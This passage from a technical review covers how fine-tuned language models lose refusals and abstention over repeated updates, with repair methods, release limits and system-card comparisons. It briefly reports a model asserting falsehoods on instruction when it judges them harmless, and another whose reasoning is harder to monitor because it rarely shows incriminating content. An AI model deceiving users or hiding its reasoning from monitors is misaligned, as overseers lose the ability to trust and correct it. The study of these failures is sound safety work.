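| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench | 44.2% | 40.2% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, AdvBench | 16.6% | 14.1% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 27.8% | 31.0% | 10.0% |

Llama's AdvBench average of 23.3% has a standard deviation of 28 points, so at least one of its checkpoints was probably much less safe. O-LoRA's effect on task scores also varied by model. It lowered the average on Qwen2.5 from 59.1 to 55.7 and worsened backward transfer from −1.7 to −8.8, but it raised the average by 1.4 points on Llama and 4.6 on Qwen3.

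It is unclear why O-LoRA protected refusals. Restricting the later adapters may have helped simply by reducing how much the weights changed. In Guo, Wu and Yiu's tests, O-LoRA had a safety score of 48.7 after three updates, slightly worse than EWC's 52.1.

Freezing is simpler, because the team excludes certain weights from training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado cite one earlier study that located safety in a small band of middle layers and another that located it in about 5% of neurons. But a frozen layer can still behave differently, because training changes the layers before it and therefore its inputs. Training can also change how later layers use its output. Guo, Chen and colleagues' activation-copying experiment suggested that the problem arises in the later layers, so freezing only the middle ones would probably leave much of it in place. They also report that LoRA, which freezes all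 the original weights, reduced the early loss of refusals compared with full fine-tuning, but protected them less as the training data grew.

The strictest option is to train every adapter from the reference model, never merge them, and have a router choose one for each request. Damage then can't accumulate across updates, but each adapter can still weaken refusals by itself. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's unprotected runs, a single update quadrupled Llama-3-8B's harmful compliance on average, and three merged updates raised it further.

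A request for help making a nerve agent looks like chemistry, so the router may send it to the chemistry adapter, whose training may have weakened refusals of such requests. A team would therefore need to test each adapter on all the harmful prompts, including those the router would normally send elsewhere. Separate adapters also can't build on each other's skills, so they don't suit update streams meant to accumulate skills.

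### Correcting an update after training

SafeLoRA edits a finished adapter and needs no safety examples. It does need the weights of both the chat model and the pretrained model it came from. For each matrix, the method is:

1. Subtract the pretrained weights from the chat model's weights to get V, the change that alignment training made.
2. Compute P = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the overall size of V.
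3. Compare the adapter's update, ΔW, with PΔW. If their cosine similarity is at or below a threshold, replace ΔW with PΔW. Otherwise keep ΔW.

SafeLoRA is meant to keep only the part of the update that lies in the same directions as alignment training. A true projection would leave an update already in those directions unchanged, but P also rescales it. If V has a single direction with a size of 0.1, P shrinks an update along that direction to a tenth of its length. SafeLoRA may therefore work partly by erasing the update.

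Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied it to the adapters from three of their unprotected sequences, with a threshold of 0.5. These are the averages for Llama:

| Model | Harmful compliance, HarmBench | Over-refusal, OR-Bench hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Three unprotected updates | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| With SafeLoRA | 20.3% | 43.7% |

Both rates moved a little over halfway back to their original values, as they might if SafeLoRA had undone about half of the training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not measure task scores after the edit, so nobody knows how much of the new skills survived. SafeLoRA made the model more cautious but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. By the estimate used for earlier methods, the threshold (c) fell from 0.5 to −0.3, and discrimination (d′) fell from 1.5 to 1.0, about its value in the original model.

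On Mistral, SafeLoRA did not help at the same threshold. Harmful compliance was 72.4% with it and 69.6% without it. In one task order, raising the threshold to 1.0 made the method replace every update and lowered compliance from 77.5% to 50.4%. That is close to the original 52.1%, so again little of the training may have been left.

The test also shows a problem with editing adapters in sequence. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained all three adapters before editing any of them, so the later adapters had been trained to correct a model that the editing then changed. Editing each one before training the next would avoid this.

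*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same difference between the chat and pretrained weights, but during training. It penalises any weight change at right angles to this alignment direction. When 10% of the data for a news-classification task was harmful, this lowered the rate of unsafe replies from 17.6% to 4.0% with no loss of accuracy. SafeLoRA lowered it to 5.6%, and accuracy fell by three points.

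This rule is nearly the reverse of SafeAnchor's, which blocks movement in the safety directions and allows it at right angles to them. SafeAnchor's safety directions are those in which small changes most affect refusals now, while *AsFT* uses the path that alignment training took. But *AsFT*'s rule has a gap, since moving straight back along that path would restore the pretrained model without any penalty. *AsFT* reports that harmful updates had a cosine similarity of about 0.0006 with the alignment direction, and random ones 0.0085. Since both kinds of update are almost entirely at right angles to that direction, the penalty may work mainly by keeping updates small.

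Merging combines models or updates by arithmetic on their weights. MagMax, one of the methods that Alssum and colleagues tested, compares how far each weight had moved from its pretrained value after safety training and after the new task, and keeps the larger movement. If safety training moved a weight by +0.3 and the new task brought it back to +0.1, MagMax restores +0.3, but if the task took it to −0.4, MagMax keeps −0.4. This reverses only some of the damage, and harmful compliance was still 16.0% after mathematics training.

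After each round of preference training, *LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) drops the smallest components of the adapter's update, shrinks the part that overlaps with earlier updates, and merges what remains into the model. The method treats all overlap as conflict, so if two updates overlap because both strengthen refusals, it weakens the second. It also replays old examples. The paper tests the method on a series of preference tasks, not on refusals during capability training.

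### Whether safety has a separate location

Projection and freezing assume that a team can find the directions or weights behind refusals, and that enough others remain for the new task. There is evidence for the first assumption. Guo, Chen and colleagues found that, in the model they started from, a single direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity of refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. They estimated that about 8 directions mattered for refusals and about 11 for science questions. Refusals therefore depend heavily on a few directions, but so does answering science questions, and the two sets of directions may overlap.

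In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) argue that the weight directions that matter for safety also matter for other capabilities. They tested five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they took the main directions in which alignment training had changed the weights as a candidate "safety subspace". They then trained the model on mathematics and, separately, on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay in those directions. This preserved more of both the mathematical skill and the harmful behaviour than keeping the part that lay in random directions.

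They then trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers and tried to remove the harm by deleting the alignment directions. As the models became less harmful, they also became worse at mathematics. Deleting random directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate with less loss of mathematical skill, so it worked better than deleting the alignment directions. When they compared whole updates, those from mathematics and harmful training overlapped most, more than the update from harmful training overlapped with a reversal of alignment.

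This is strong evidence against SafeLoRA's choice of directions, because Ponkshe and colleagues built their directions from the same weight differences. It is weaker evidence against SafeAnchor, which finds its directions from the gradients of refusals. Ponkshe and colleagues also mainly tested whether harmful lessons could be removed from an update, rather than whether refusals could be protected from harmless lessons.

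Their results on activations do not rule out separation either. They compared the directions along which activations vary most and found that harmful and mathematical prompts shared many of them. Two kinds of prompt can share most of their variation and still differ consistently along one minor direction. Cao and colleagues did separate harmful requests from harmless ones using linear probes.

SafeAnchor's results suggest that refusals and the new tasks depend on some of the same directions. Strict projection blocked only about 8 of 131,072 directions, yet the average task score fell by 4.4 points. Blocking eight random directions should have had almost no effect, so if the score is accurate, the new tasks relied heavily on the same few directions as refusals.

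Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's replay experiments on Mistral showed that preserving the refusal direction in a model's activations is a poor guide to its behaviour. Their results for Llama, and for both replay signals together, point the same way. The table gives the direction's cosine similarity to the original after three updates:

| Training | Mistral, similarity | Mistral, harmful compliance | Llama, similarity | Llama, harmful compliance |
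|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.737 | 69.6% | 0.891 | 38.3% |
| Stored answers | 0.718 | 1.0% | 0.827 | 1.2% |
| Logits | 0.976 | 46.7% | 0.995 | 4.9% |
| Both | 0.960 | 7.1% | 0.992 | 1.4% |

On Llama too, the direction turned furthest with stored answers, which gave the lowest harmful compliance. Mistral's direction was almost equally well preserved with logits alone and with both signals, but harmful compliance was 46.7% with logits alone and 7.1% with both. However, these results are not direct evidence about directions in the weights.

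### Whether a long stream runs out of room

Judging by the number of dimensions alone, there is plenty of room for repeated updates. A layer 4,096 numbers wide can fit 256 rank-16 adapters that are all at right angles to one another. If SafeAnchor added eight new directions at every update and never dropped any, it would protect only 160 of 131,072 directions after 20 updates.

The useful directions could run out much sooner. Guo, Wu and Yiu protected more directions by raising the share of the total effect that the protected set had to cover from 80% to 95%. The safety score rose from 82.8 to 85.9, but the task score fell from 62.0 to 59.8. A series of fine-tuning rounds that gradually protected more directions would probably face the same trade-off.

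They acknowledge that a long sequence might exhaust the free directions and report no sign of it after five updates. The supporting measurements cover only three updates, over which the number of protected directions stayed near eight. But their merging rule tends to keep that number constant, because it drops whatever the old and new directions do not share. If eight old directions are paired with eight new ones, each pair with a cosine similarity of 0.91, then eight averaged directions account for 95.5% of the combined variance, and a rule that keeps 90% of the variance retains only those eight.

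Protection can therefore drift even when the count doesn't grow. The similarity between successive sets of directions was 0.91, 0.89 and 0.87 over the three updates, and 0.82 between the first set and the last. By that measure, about a third of the original set's squared length was no longer protected.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, give a theoretical reason why even a small leak could matter. They assume that refusals depend on a few sensitive directions and that training on a new task starts out at right angles to them. As the weights move, the task's gradient changes, and the curvature of its loss can turn later steps towards the sensitive directions. The movement resembles constant acceleration, so the distance grows with the square of the training time, t. Damage grows with the square of the distance:

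distance ∝ γt², so damage ∝ λγ²t⁴

Here γ measures how strongly the task's curvature turns the path, and λ is the smallest curvature of the safety loss in the sensitive directions. Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16, at least early in training. The main proof assumes small changes and a model that starts out perfectly aligned.

Springer and colleagues conclude that existing projection methods deal only with the start of training. This criticism is fair for any method that checks the directions once and then trains freely. SafeAnchor projects at every step, which also blocks the sideways acceleration as long as the sensitive directions don't move. However, they could move during an update, and SafeAnchor identifies them again only when the update ends.

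A team that uses projection can watch for this by identifying the protected directions more often and recording how much of each task gradient the method removes. If that share grows from one update to the next, the new tasks increasingly depend on protected directions, and further protection will reduce learning more.

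## Deciding on release and repairing a model that fails

None of the protective methods prevents all damage, so after every update the team must decide whether to release, repair or discard the checkpoint. The specification already sets a limit for each behaviour, and breaching any one of them should block the release, however much the new skill improved. If the team allowed trade-offs, it would have to decide how many extra points in coding justify one more harmful answer about nerve agents, while under pressure to release a finished model.

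### Why the last release is the wrong baseline

Suppose a team lets harmful compliance rise by up to one percentage point per update, measured against the previous release. A model that starts at 3% can then reach 23% after 20 updates without failing a check. If the limit is relative instead, and each release may refuse 5% fewer harmful requests than the one before, a refusal rate of 97% can fall to about 35% after 20 updates (0.97 × 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.35).

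Small test sets make a gradual decline hard to notice. On 240 prompts, a one-point drop is two or three replies, well within the margin of error, so each update appears to change nothing. If every update is compared with the same fixed reference model, the losses add up until they are visible. If each update loses one point and the total allowance is three, the fourth update would exceed it.

A total allowance of three points over 20 updates leaves 0.15 points for each. Most controlled tests stop at five updates or fewer, so a team can't know in advance whether its protection method will stay within that limit. If the allowance runs out, the team can go back to the reference model and train it once on all the accumulated data.

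### A hidden test set

Testing many candidates on the same prompts makes the chosen one look better than it is. Suppose a team trains ten candidates, each with a true harmful compliance rate of 6%, and tests them on 240 prompts. Each measured rate will typically be off by about 1.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the ten rates will average about 3.6%, so the team will probably find a candidate that passes a 4% limit. Sharing prompts partly correlates the candidates' errors, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

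A hidden test set corrects for this. Someone outside the training team runs it once on a checkpoint that has passed the ordinary tests and reports only which limits the checkpoint met. After several uses, they should replace some prompts and run the reference model on the new ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar precaution. Half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data.

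### Exceptions and changes of policy

Someone will eventually ask to release a checkpoint that breaches a limit. Whoever can approve the exception shouldn't also be responsible for the release date or the new skill. The exception should be in writing and state the measured value, which users will get the model, and when the exception expires. It shouldn't change the limit or the reference model, because the next update would then be judged against a standard that already includes the breach.

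Sometimes a narrower release avoids the need for an exception. If a checkpoint exceeds the limit only when the company's system prompt is absent, the company can offer it in its own app, where the prompt is always present, and withhold it from customers who write their own system prompts.

A policy change can look like a regression in the results. The team can tell them apart if it recorded the change before training and listed the affected prompts. For example, the company serving pharmacists has 20 prompts about lethal doses among its 200 harmful ones. Suppose the updated model complies with 24 requests it used to refuse, 18 of them about doses. Those 18 follow the new policy, while the other six are a regression of 3.3 percentage points on the remaining 180 prompts.

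Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes an intended change of this kind. The new model's safeguards let all users search source code for vulnerabilities, while those of its predecessor, Fable 5, did not. In a less clear case from the card, the model declined to name an injection dose when asked, but then described in detail how to make an injection safer. Many such replies discouraged drug use, but Anthropic's deliberately strict grading still counted them as failures. A company that wants its model to give this advice has to say so in its policy before it can decide whether such replies are a regression.

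### What the laboratories report

Large developers publish system cards, which are reports on a new model's tests, and these usually compare it with recent predecessors. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in seven languages on harmful and harmless requests from 16 policy areas. The harmless response rate is the share of harmful requests where the reply did not help with the harm. Claude.ai is Anthropic's consumer product, and its system prompt includes safety instructions:

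| Model | Harmless responses, no system prompt | Harmless responses, Claude.ai | Over-refusal, no system prompt | Over-refusal, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |

Without a system prompt, the share of harmful replies rose from 3.1% for Fable 5 to 5.3% for Fable 5.1, a much larger change than the published margins of error. Over-refusal was already almost zero, so its rate can't show whether the model became more permissive or less discerning. The increase in harmful replies disappears with Claude.ai's system prompt, but a business that builds on the model without similar instructions doesn't get that benefit. Anthropic does apply further safeguards in production that these tests left out.

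Even this comparison depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the result as almost two points below Opus 5, its previous release, but it is 2.3 points below Fable 5, the earlier model in the same line.

The card also discloses two changes in honesty. Fable 5.1 more often goes along with a system prompt that tells it to assert something it knows is false, if it judges the falsehood fairly harmless. On factual questions without access to documents, it abstains less often than Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with looser safeguards, and gives both more right and more wrong answers. Its net accuracy score barely changed. A net score can stay the same despite such a shift. For example, a model with 50 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 30 abstentions has the same net score, 30, as one with 57 right, 27 wrong and 16 abstentions.

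Earlier Claude models had regressions too. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than their predecessors, and it fixed most of this by changing the Claude.ai system prompt. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but refused more legitimate ones, which a shift in the refusal threshold alone could explain.

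Fable 5.2 followed in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes its card, which describes the model as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" when helping with biology research. The phrase refers to how well the model judged ideas, not to how closely its stated confidence matched its accuracy.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol on all of the company's safety evaluations, handled harmful requests more safely, and refused fewer harmless ones. It also discloses that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol because its written reasoning is less likely to include incriminating information.

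Some of these comparisons favour the new model by design. OpenAI built its main safety benchmark around conversations that its existing models handled badly. A new model can score higher on such a set even if it fails just as often overall, because it may fail in other conversations. OpenAI acknowledges a related problem with its fixed jailbreak tests, whose prompts attackers wrote to defeat earlier models. The same problem may affect its cybersecurity jailbreak results, in which OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A team's test set should therefore include plenty of prompts that the previous model handled well.

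Before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, outside testers at SecureBio found a regression in its refusals when OpenAI's separate biological classifiers were switched off (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). Earlier models had refused requests on SecureBio's screening-evasion benchmark, but an early variant of Astra rarely did. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated configurations on November 6. The updated variant refused every request. With the full production safeguards on, every variant had refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the problem. All the variants shared one underlying checkpoint, so the fix may not have involved retraining.

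Both companies rerun older models on their current tests, which makes the comparisons within a card fairer, but both warn that a model's results can differ from one card to the next. The comparisons are with recent releases, as when Anthropic judged Opus 5 against Opus 4.8, so readers can't add up the changes over many releases. A loss of one point per release would be hard to see in these documents, but it would show up if every table included the same old model.

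### Restoring abstention after fine-tuning

When a checkpoint fails, the best repair depends on whether the model has lost an ability or just stopped using it. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* that fine-tuned models can still detect questions they can't answer but no longer abstain on them. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, it abstained far less often.

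Their first piece of evidence is that abstention returned quickly when they trained the model on examples that included "I don't know" answers, with their honesty score rebounding within 60 training steps. The second is that linear probes fitted to the original model's activations still separated answerable from unanswerable questions when applied to the fine-tuned model.

The probes used FalseQA, whose unanswerable questions rest on false premises. They may therefore be detecting odd questions rather than gaps in the model's knowledge. Shen and colleagues' Llama-3-8B lost a similar separation after learning invented facts, so the ability may survive some kinds of update but not others.

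Shi, Wang and colleagues' repair changes weights directly. It uses 128 examples for honesty and 128 for the new task:

1. Score each neuron's importance for honesty and for the task, by the same kind of squared gradient that elastic weight consolidation uses.
2. Give each neuron a priority of s_honesty × log(s_honesty / s_task), and select the top half in each layer.
3. Find the 40% of layers where fine-tuning changed the selected neurons most.
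4. Return the selected neurons in those layers to their values before fine-tuning.
5. Adjust them to compensate for the neurons that keep their new values, so that the layer's outputs on the honesty examples stay close to the original model's.

The method changes about 20% of the weights. A neuron that matters equally for honesty and the task has a priority of log(1) = 0, so it usually keeps its fine-tuned value even if it is very important for honesty.

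The table compares this with other repairs and with rehearsal, which mixes some "I don't know" examples into the original fine-tuning. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines with the share of its abstentions that are correct. The gap is the abstention rate on unanswerable questions minus the rate on answerable ones. Both are averages over five test sets:

| Method | Extra examples | Time | F1 | Gap, points | HotpotQA accuracy |
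|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | – | 52.0 | 31.1 | 30.7% |
| Rehearsal | small share of training data | – | 63.7 | 5.7 | 29.2% |
| Supervised retraining | 5,000 | 8.8 min | 70.6 | 33.4 | 27.1% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 5,000 | 42.8 min | 71.5 | 37.4 | 29.0% |
| Preference training (ORPO) | 9,000 | 31.0 min | 70.3 | 39.9 | 29.6% |
| Neuron restoration | 256 | 3.9 min | 72.8 | 42.6 | 30.3% |

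Neuron restoration scores best on both honesty measures, takes the least time and reduces accuracy only slightly. Adding examples of appropriate uncertainty to the prompt, the repair that needs the fewest resources, does worse than no repair, with an F1 of 25.6 and a gap of 14.3.

### Why F1 is misleading here

Rehearsal raised F1 by almost 12 points while nearly eliminating the gap, but a model that declines every question would do much the same. If half the questions are unanswerable, half of that model's abstentions are correct and it catches every unanswerable question, so its F1 is 66.7. Rehearsal scored between 66.9 and 69.3 on four of the test sets, whose published versions are roughly balanced. The fifth set, SelfAware, has 1,032 unanswerable questions and 2,337 answerable ones, so declining everything would score about 47, compared with 48.5 for rehearsal.

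For a balanced set, F1 and the gap determine both abstention rates:

abstention on unanswerable questions = F1 × (1 − gap) / (2 × (1 − F1))

Here F1 and the gap are fractions, and subtracting the gap gives the rate on answerable questions. These are the implied rates, with unanswerable questions first:

| Test set | No repair | Rehearsal | Neuron restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 50% / 26% | 99% / 97% | 89% / 71% |
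| Non-existent concepts | 24% / 10% | about 100% / 99% | 82% / 46% |
| RefuNQ | 20% / 3% | 94% / 87% | 79% / 41% |
| Known-Unknown Questions | 54% / 4% | about 100% / 88% | 92% / 30% |

Neuron restoration made the model decline far more questions, both answerable and unanswerable. When d′ is calculated for abstention as it is for refusal, discrimination between the two kinds rose from about 0.6 to 1.0 on non-existent concepts but changed by no more than 0.1 on the other three sets. So the repair mostly lowered the threshold for saying "I don't know". This fits the argument that the model had kept some ability to tell the questions apart, but the restored model declined 30% to 71% of answerable questions, which would disappoint most users of a product. Some of those abstentions may be right, because an 8-billion-parameter model won't know every answer.

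The 60-step rebound may also be a threshold change. Supervised retraining on the same kind of examples raised F1 by almost 19 points but widened the gap by only 2 points. After fine-tuning on medical questions instead, retraining raised F1 but lowered the gap from 34.6 to 23.7 points.

Shi, Wang and colleagues report that neuron restoration recovers 33.25% of the lost honesty. Calculating that share requires the score before fine-tuning, which their main results table omits. Restoration raised average F1 over the fine-tuned models by 40% after HotpotQA and 28% after the medical task. The 33.25% may therefore be an average improvement over the fine-tuned models rather than the share of the loss recovered.

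Choosing the right neurons mattered, but perhaps less than the method's name suggests. Restoring random neurons while keeping the compensation step raised the gap after HotpotQA to 36.3 points, giving almost half of the full method's improvement. Restoring random neurons without compensation lowered the gap to 23.0 points, which was worse than no repair.

The medical accuracy figures also need explaining. The fine-tuned model scored 10.3% on MedMCQA, which has four options per question, so guessing should score about 25%. Unless the test required written answers, either the model or the scoring script was failing, and "no loss of accuracy" would mean little.

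### Choosing a repair

Brief retraining needs only a set of examples and a few minutes of computing. But like a replay buffer, the set needs to include answerable questions alongside unanswerable ones and harmless requests alongside harmful ones.

Restoring weights requires an earlier version of the model. Shi, Wang and colleagues repaired models after a single fine-tuning, so it was clear which version to use. After repeated updates, the team has to choose between the reference model, which lacks the skills taught since, and the last release, which retains any accumulated damage. The team faces the same choice when picking a distillation teacher. Nobody has compared the two models for this repair.

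A third option is to leave the failed checkpoint's weights unchanged and add a separate adapter trained to restore refusals or abstention. The team can scale down or remove the adapter if the model becomes too cautious. But the adapter is fitted to one checkpoint, and further fine-tuning changes the activations it works on, so it needs retesting and perhaps retraining after each update.

SafeTune, the software library that Seth and colleagues describe, puts more than 30 published methods behind one interface. It groups them into four approaches, which differ in what the team has to supply:

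| Approach | What the team supplies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weight recovery | The failed checkpoint, plus aligned and base reference models | A patched checkpoint within seconds |
| Constrained retraining | The base model and the team's own training data | A new checkpoint after hours of training |
| Unlearning | The failed checkpoint, with examples to forget and to retain | A retrained checkpoint |
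| Steering | Any model, plus precomputed steering data | A wrapper that intervenes as the model runs |

The choice of repair method often depends on which data and weights the team still has. A team that didn't keep its training data can't repeat the fine-tuning with a constraint, and one without the base model can't subtract its weights from the aligned model's to obtain a safety direction. The library includes a guide that suggests a starting method based on the measured damage and the team's access to data and weights, and describes the method's likely drawbacks.

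The choice of repair depends just as much on the kind of damage. If steering mainly moves the threshold for refusal, as Dong and colleagues' experiment suggests, it suits a checkpoint that has become too permissive but not one that can no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

SafeTune can also audit a checkpoint without repairing it. It tests every version with the same prompts, judges and settings, and records the measured damage. Because its refusal rate is an average over seven test sets, a 35-point fall on one lowers it by only five points if the others hold steady. Seth and colleagues themselves warn against treating a higher average as certification. SafeTune generates replies deterministically, which makes results repeatable but misses the extra harmful compliance that Fraser and colleagues found in some models at a higher temperature. A team can add its own tests, and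 will need to for abstention and calibration, because the default suite covers only refusals, over-refusals and capability.

A repaired model is a new checkpoint, however it was repaired, so its earlier passes no longer count. The team has to retest everything, including the behaviours that were fine before. Shi, Wang and colleagues measured honesty and the new task, but not harmful compliance or over-refusal. The team should also limit the number of repair attempts, because each one is another chance to pass by luck. SafeAnchor, for example, limits triggered replay to two rounds.

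### One release decision

In an invented example, a software company has released five updates of its support model, and update 6 teaches the model to write database queries. The company has 2,000 harmful prompts, 1,000 harmless ones, and 1,000 questions for each of the two kinds of abstention. It relabels the abstention questions before scoring. A rate passes only if it stays within its limit after allowing for the 95% margin of error.

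| Measure | Limit | Reference | Update 5 | Update 6 | First repair | Second repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | at most 6% | 3.0% | 4.2% | 4.6% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Over-refusal | at most 11% | 8.0% | 8.4% | 7.0% | 14.0% | 8.6% |
| Abstention, unanswerable | at least 79% | 84% | 82% | 78% | 93% | 82% |
| Abstention, answerable | at most 8% | 5% | 5% | 4% | 31% | 6% |
| Calibration error (ECE) | at most 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
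| Query writing | at least 70 | 41 | 48 | 74 | 73 | 72 |

Update 6 writes queries far better than update 5 and passes every limit except the minimum abstention rate on unanswerable questions. Its abstention rate is four points lower than update 5's, a drop that a tolerance of five points per release would have allowed. But it is six points lower than the reference model's and below the minimum. The product manager asks for an exception because query writing improved by 26 points. The head of risk, who has no stake in the launch date, finds no policy change that would explain the drop and refuses.

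The team first tries to repair update 6 by training it for 60 steps on unanswerable questions paired with the answer "I don't know". Abstention on those questions rises to 93%, which fixes the original breach, but the model now also declines 31% of answerable questions and 14% of harmless requests, and both rates breach their limits.

The team starts again from update 6, adding answerable questions on the same subjects and harmless requests with helpful answers. The second repair lowers the query-writing score by two points but meets every limit. A colleague outside the team then tests the model once on the hidden test set. The model complies with 4.3% of harmful requests, refuses 9.1% of harmless ones, and abstains on 81.7% of unanswerable questions and 6.2% of answerable ones. Its calibration error is 0.09 and its query-writing score is 71. All of these results pass, and the company releases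 the model.

The team will test update 7 against the same limits and reference model. With 1,000 questions, a checkpoint needs a measured abstention rate of about 81.5% to keep the lower end of its margin of error above 79%, so there is almost no room for another drop. Before training starts, the team adds abstention examples to the replay buffer and begins writing more test questions to narrow the margin of error.
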